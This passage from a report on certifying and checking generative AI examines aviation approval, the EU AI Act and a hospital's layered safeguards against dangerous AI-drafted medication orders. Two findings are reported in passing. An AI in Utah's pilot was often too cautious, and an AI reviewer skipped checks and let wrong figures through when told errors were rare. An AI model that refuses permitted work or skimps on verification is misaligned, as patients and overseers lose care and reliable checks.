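At the most demanding level, engineers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to account for any code that serves no requirement. For each decision in the program, tests must show that every condition can change the outcome by itself. If a decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, this takes at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

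This method reveals little about a language model. The program that runs the model is fairly short and does much the same multiplications for every input, so a few tests can exercise nearly all its code. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can identify which ones implement a rule such as "never exceed the maximum dose". Randomness is a smaller obstacle, because engineers can freeze a model and make its outputs repeatable, as described earlier.

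The FAA and EASA are both working on ways to certify machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stop learning before release from those that keep learning in use, and recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. The roadmap is a plan, so manufacturers can't certify a system by following it. EASA has gone further, proposing detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025 after earlier papers on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Those papers concentrate on models trained for a defined task. None of these documents sets out a way to get a general-purpose language model approved to control a flight-critical function.

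Manufacturers can still use generative models during development. If a model drafts flight software and engineers verify it in full under DO-178C, the evidence comes from their verification, not from the model. The same division of work would apply to the hospital's dose calculator.

Approval before use can also fail, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA doesn't allow designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct the problem. The error was in the requirements for MCAS, which the code implemented correctly.

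The manufacturer is held responsible for such an error in a way that few AI companies have been so far. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, Congress tightened the certification law in December 2020, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA. In aviation, investigators establish the cause of a failure, and the resulting change applies to every aircraft of the type. This is probably the part of aviation's system that other fields most lack. Fining one lawyer in Louisiana, for example, doesn't change the software that other lawyers use.

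### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes one set of duties on "high-risk" AI systems in many fields. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for a list of sensitive uses.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain that level throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It sets no maximum error rate, so the appropriate level could differ greatly between a dose calculator and a system that sorts job applications.

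Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article names automation bias as a danger they should stay aware of. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the physicians in Pakistan who followed faulty advice had taken a course on evaluating AI critically. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

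Neither article applies yet. Under the Act, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Once the duties apply, providers that break them could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

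The Act would treat the three fields differently:

- In courts, it covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's use of a chatbot to draft a brief. The software behind most fabricated citations would therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 15.
- In medicine, it covers AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The hospital's software would probably be one of these.
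- In aviation, the two articles do not apply directly. The EU instead has to take their requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is one reason for EASA's proposal.

The Act doesn't compensate people injured by a system. A separate EU law, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still prove the defect and the damage, although courts can presume a defect in some cases where proving it is too technically difficult.

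### Sanctions, pilots and approval compared

| | Courts | Utah's pilots | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone checks | After filing, if anyone notices | Before release at first, then afterwards on a sample | Before the first flight, with investigations after accidents |
| Who mainly answers | The person who signs | The company | The manufacturer |
| Has it worked? | Errors fell only after models improved | No serious incidents in early reports, but too few cases to judge | Strong control over code, weaker control over wrong assumptions |

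Punishing the author afterwards is a reasonable default for errors in a routine civil claim, because an opponent or judge is likely to catch them and a court can reverse them on appeal. The same approach would be reckless for medication orders, because no opponent checks the patient's prescription and no appeal can undo the harm from an overdose. Payne's case falls between the two, since the court could replace the order but could not give back the time.

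A pilot program can reveal common problems before they affect many people, as Utah's did when doctors found that the AI was often too cautious. But it can't show that fatal errors are rare, and it protects patients less as their number grows and doctors review less. Utah could reduce this problem by basing each cut in review on an error rate that the evidence supports, instead of on a fixed number of patients. For a drug whose misuse can kill, doctors might then have to continue their reviews indefinitely.

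Approval before use offers the most protection against irreversible harm, but it depends on the product staying the same for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a hospital that had to repeat full certification for each new model would always be using an old one. That may be acceptable, since an old model with a known error rate is safer than a new one with an unknown rate. But the delay also harms patients. If approval takes three years, a patient in rural Utah who can't find a doctor goes without the system for that time, and courts and regulators don't record the doses she misses as errors.

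## How should the parts be combined, and when should a generative model be left out?

Whichever rules apply, the hospital has to estimate how many dangerous orders its finished system would let through. All rates in the hospital calculations below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose the model gets 1 draft in 200 dangerously wrong. This is five times the rate assumed so far, and a prudent starting point for a hospital that hasn't tested its model. Mechanical checks stop 95% of the dangerous drafts, and pharmacists catch 80% of the rest.

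| Stage | Dangerous orders a day | Dangerous orders in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The model's drafts | 5 | 18,250 |
| After mechanical checks | 0.25 | 913 |
| After the pharmacists' review | 0.05 | 183 |

One order in 20,000 gets through. That is one every 20 days, or about 180 times the hospital's limit of one in ten years.

More dangerous orders get through if the two layers miss the same cases. Suppose the hospital tests each layer separately on 100 dangerous orders. The checks stop 95 and the pharmacists catch 80, but all 80 could be among the 95. This is quite plausible, because a tenfold overdose is easy for both to catch, while a normal dose of the wrong drug is hard for both. If the pharmacists catch none of the five that the checks miss, one dangerous order gets through for every 4,000 orders, or one every four days. If they catch two of the five, about one gets through a week.

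The separate tests therefore show only that the combined rate is between zero and 1 in 4,000. To get a useful figure, the hospital has to test its pharmacists on errors that the checks missed.

### A safer design

The hospital could let the model choose only from a list of approved orders, each with a fixed drug, dose, route and schedule. Samani and Atkeson call the options open to a model its "latitude", and point out that something other than the model has to enforce the limits. The hospital could use ordinary software to reject any order not on the list. The model then couldn't invent a dose, though it could still choose the wrong order.

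Suppose the list prevents 80% of the dangerous drafts, leaving 3,650 in ten years. The checks' 95% catch rate may not hold for these, because the list mostly prevents extreme doses, which the checks would have stopped anyway. If the list prevents only half of the 913 errors that used to pass the checks, 456 will still pass, rather than the 183 expected at a 95% catch rate. The unchanged checks would then catch only 87.5% of the remaining dangerous drafts.

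Three more changes deal with the remaining errors. The software abstains on rare drugs, so clinicians write those orders by hand. For high-risk drugs such as insulin and opioids, a pharmacist makes an independent second entry to compare with the draft. For all other drugs, the screen shows each field beside the words it came from in the note.

| Change | Assumption | Dangerous orders left, in ten years |
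|---|---|---|
| Approved list and mechanical checks | Half of the 913 errors remain | 456 |
| Abstention on rare drugs | 5% of orders contain half of these errors | 228 |
| Second entry for high-risk drugs | 15% of orders contain 80% of these errors, and second entry misses 2% of them | 49 |
| Source text beside each field | Pharmacists catch 90% of the errors in other orders | 8 |
| Hand-written orders for rare drugs | Clinicians get 2 in 10,000 wrong before checks and review | 9 |

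The new design lets through about 1 dangerous order in 425,000. That rate is 21 times lower than the first design's but still nine times the hospital's limit. Even if pharmacists entered every order a second time, about five dangerous orders would get through in ten years, mainly because the model and the pharmacist would misread some notes in the same way. Small vials and delays could make some of these orders less harmful.

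The hospital would have to replace all of these assumptions with measurements. It can get the rate of dangerous drafts and the share that involve rare or high-risk drugs from shadow running, and the pharmacists' catch rates from planted errors. It should measure most carefully how often the second entry repeats the model's mistake, because the total rises from 9 to 23 if that rate is 10% instead of 2%. By comparison, the total rises to about 14 if rare drugs account for a fifth of the errors instead of half.

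### When is a draft worth having?

A draft has value only if the drafting time it saves exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected loss from missed errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, avoids having to put a price on errors by calculating a break-even cost:

break-even cost of a missed error = net time saved per task / extra missed errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task after accounting for checking time, but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile only if fixing a missed error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours.

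Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4, an older model, handled it badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those who didn't, but only 70.6% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes, the break-even point.

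To apply the test, the hospital also needs the error rate of its present process. If clinicians make a dangerous error in 2 of every 10,000 orders they write by hand, and pharmacists catch 80% of these, 1 order in 25,000 reaches a patient with a dangerous error, or 146 in ten years. The first design lets through 1 in 20,000, which is one extra dangerous order per 100,000. If each draft saves a minute, the design breaks even only if one extra dangerous order is no worse than losing 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of one clinician's work. Few hospitals would accept an extra overdose to save that much time.

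More careful reading would not solve the problem cheaply. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who looks for an error finds it after κ minutes on average, and the chance that she still hasn't found it falls exponentially with time. A missed error costs c minutes and a caught one costs R minutes to fix. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average, so she should stop when the remaining error rate reaches

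κ/(c − R)

If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, this rate is about 0.85%. The model's own error rate, q, does not appear in the formula, so until a model is good enough to use without checking, improving it makes the work faster but not more accurate.

The time a pharmacist needs is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of q to the target rate. To get from 1 in 200 to 1 in 3.65 million by reading alone, she would need 9.8κ. If she typically finds an error in one minute, she would spend almost ten minutes checking an order that takes one minute to write. An order has only a few fields, so she would run out of things to check well before then, and further reading wouldn't correct a note she had misunderstood.

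Reviewers also need to know how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo had an AI model check 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times stated in the prompt, the skipped checks saved 21 minutes per brief, but the resulting errors lost 135 minutes per brief. The experiment tested only one AI reviewer and no people, but it suggests that a hospital should test a vendor's error rate before passing it on to its pharmacists.

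*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so organisations will tend to use unverified output rather than slow down to check it. For example, a hospital that measured only the time saved would count skipped reviews as an improvement.

### The verification-value paradox

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that generative AI often adds little or no net value in legal practice, because the need to check its output grows with the tool's efficiency. Lawyers have to check everything because they must not mislead a court, and language models can produce false statements without any sign that they are false. Yuvaraj's shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls the claim about net value a hypothesis and explains that mistakes become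 more damaging as people trust AI more.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the paradox with a research task that takes ten hours by hand. An AI tool returns an answer with 25 citations, and checking them could take eight hours or more. A careful lawyer would have read those cases anyway, so the AI neither adds nor removes most of that work, and it saves at most two hours.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the legal magazine Slaw, similarly argues that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and experts. It adds that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of checking time, that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, and that people also misstate cases. A practising lawyer replied in the comments that invented cases create a new kind of work, because someone searching for a case that doesn't exist may need a long time to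 be sure it doesn't. The lawyer also pointed out that checking citations doesn't reveal what the AI left out.

The best evidence against the paradox is a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, in which law students completed six tasks with or without AI. AI improved the quality of their work and significantly raised productivity on five of the tasks, by 38% to 115% with a legal research tool and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with the research tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The trial shows that the gains can be large, but the students didn't face the penalties that make a practising lawyer check every line.

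Lijo's formula suggests when Yuvaraj would be right. Checking time depends on the error rate multiplied by the cost of a missed error. If a model makes a tenth as many errors, checking takes 2.3κ minutes less, but using it for work where mistakes cost ten times as much adds those minutes back. The gain disappears only if the stakes rise as fast as the error rate falls. That may happen in a firm that keeps giving its AI more important work, but it isn't inevitable. In line with this, Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

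Product design also affects the cost of checking. Raworth (2026), in *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden*, cites a survey of 850 senior legal professionals in which 67% worried that checking could cost more than AI saves. He wants vendors to show each source in context, along with what the software didn't search or couldn't read. He also suggests testing a product on a closed case whose gaps the firm already knows, and timing how long it takes to get usable work. Raworth's company sells such software, but a firm can run his test without relying on his claims.

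### When to leave the model out

A generative model is a poor fit for a task if no sound check exists and the system has no safe state. Either problem alone may be manageable, since a sound check can block wrong outputs and a safe state gives people time to find them. Without either safeguard, a wrong output can take effect before anyone can stop it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers systems that control equipment such as dams and water plants. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in those systems.

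The required reliability also depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* tells public bodies not to use AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or rights.

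A model is also not worth using if reviewing its output takes as long as doing the work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, models a workflow in which an expert reviews each output and does the task herself if the output isn't good enough. Lijo calculates from its data that experts took 404 minutes per task on average and that reviewing an output took 109. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would therefore make the work only 3.7 times faster, because an expert would still have to review each output.

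Finally, a conventional program may be enough. Barking Iguana's *Where Generative AI Helps and Where It Hurts*, a post on a technology blog, gives the example of an insurer that must decide whether a policy covers a claim. When a model is given the same claim twice, about an unlocked car on a driveway, its output is first no and then yes. The post recommends using fixed rules to make the decision and name the clause that applies, and using a model only to write the letter explaining the decision. CISA and the UK playbook advise organisations to consider established technology before AI.

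The hospital's new design has this problem. Once pharmacists have written a list of approved orders, clinicians can choose from it themselves. If choosing takes 20 seconds, the model saves 20 seconds on each of 950 orders, or a little over five hours a day. Entering 150 high-risk orders a second time, at a minute each, takes two and a half of those hours.

Leaving the model out might be just as safe. Clinicians who get 2 orders in 10,000 dangerously wrong make 730 such errors in ten years. If mechanical checks stop 95% of these and pharmacists catch 80% of the rest, about seven reach patients, compared with nine for the system with the model. The assumptions are too rough for that difference to be meaningful, and clinicians may sometimes click on the wrong line of a list. But most of the improvement comes from ordinary software, so the hospital should try that first and then see how much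 work a model could still save.

### What a model can still do

A model that is unfit to write orders may still help find errors in orders that people write. If it misses an error, the order is no more dangerous than it would have been without the model, provided that the pharmacists still check as carefully. To keep them careful, the hospital could show them the model's warnings only after they finish their own review.

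If the model flags 70% of the dangerous orders that the clinicians, checks and pharmacists all miss, the number that get through in ten years falls from seven to about two. That is closer to the hospital's limit than any design in which the model writes the orders. If the model also wrongly flags 1% of correct orders, someone has to review ten false alarms a day. The 70% is optimistic, because errors that have passed three safeguards are likely to be hard for the model to catch too.

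Checking for errors isn't always worth the cost. In another of Lijo's tests, a weaker AI model drafted 20 briefs, and a stronger one checked every line and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as using the stronger one alone. A second check makes more sense for an order that could kill a patient than for a brief that is almost always right.

A model can also supply suggestions to a process that weighs them against other evidence. Samani and Atkeson describe COCO-TAMP, a robot system that uses a language model's knowledge of where people usually keep household objects. Combining this knowledge with the robot's observations by a fixed statistical method cut average planning and execution time by 62.7% in simulation. A variant that let the language model update the robot's estimates itself failed in three of five trials. The hospital could let a model suggest which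 patient records a pharmacist should read first, because a poor suggestion would change only the order of her work.

### The human error rate or an absolute target

The new design fails the hospital's absolute target of one dangerous order in ten years, but it is 17 times safer than the present process, which lets through 146 in the same period. If the hospital rejected the design and changed nothing else, about 14 more patients a year would receive a dangerous order than if it adopted it. Rejecting an imperfect system can do more harm than adopting it, although the harm is less visible because nobody blames the hospital for errors it was already making.

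A standard based on comparison with people is also much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 order in 25,000 reaches a patient dangerously wrong, the hospital needs 75,000 orders (75 days' worth) without such an error, instead of 11 million. If the new design's true error rate is 1 in 425,000, it has an 84% chance of passing.

But the human error rate is often unknown, and the figure of 2 in 10,000 is an assumption. A hospital notices some of its errors only when they harm someone. If clinicians get 1 order in 100,000 dangerously wrong, the present process lets through about seven dangerous orders in ten years, and the new design offers no improvement. Slaw is right that critics of AI shouldn't assume people are accurate, but supporters of AI shouldn't assume the opposite.

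An average can also hide a change in who is harmed. The new system might protect many patients on common drugs while endangering a few whom a clinician would have treated correctly. A faulty update to a shared model could also cause the same mistake at 100 hospitals on the same morning, before anyone has noticed a pattern, whereas clinicians at those hospitals make different mistakes on different days.

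With an absolute target, a dangerous process isn't acceptable merely because the old one was worse, and engineers have a fixed limit to design for. But someone has to choose the number, usually by drawing on experience. Even aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from the accident rate of the aircraft then in service.

The hospital can use both standards for different decisions. To decide whether to adopt a system, it should compare the system with the safest alternative it could put in place, which may be an improved version of the present process. Here the alternative is the approved list with mechanical checks and no model, so the hospital can reject the model without leaving patients worse off. A patient in rural Utah who can't find a doctor may have no such alternative, and a system that makes occasional errors could still be safer than going without treatment. The hospital can then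 use the absolute target to measure how far the chosen system still has to improve, and it should keep working towards that target even after the system is safer than its clinicians.
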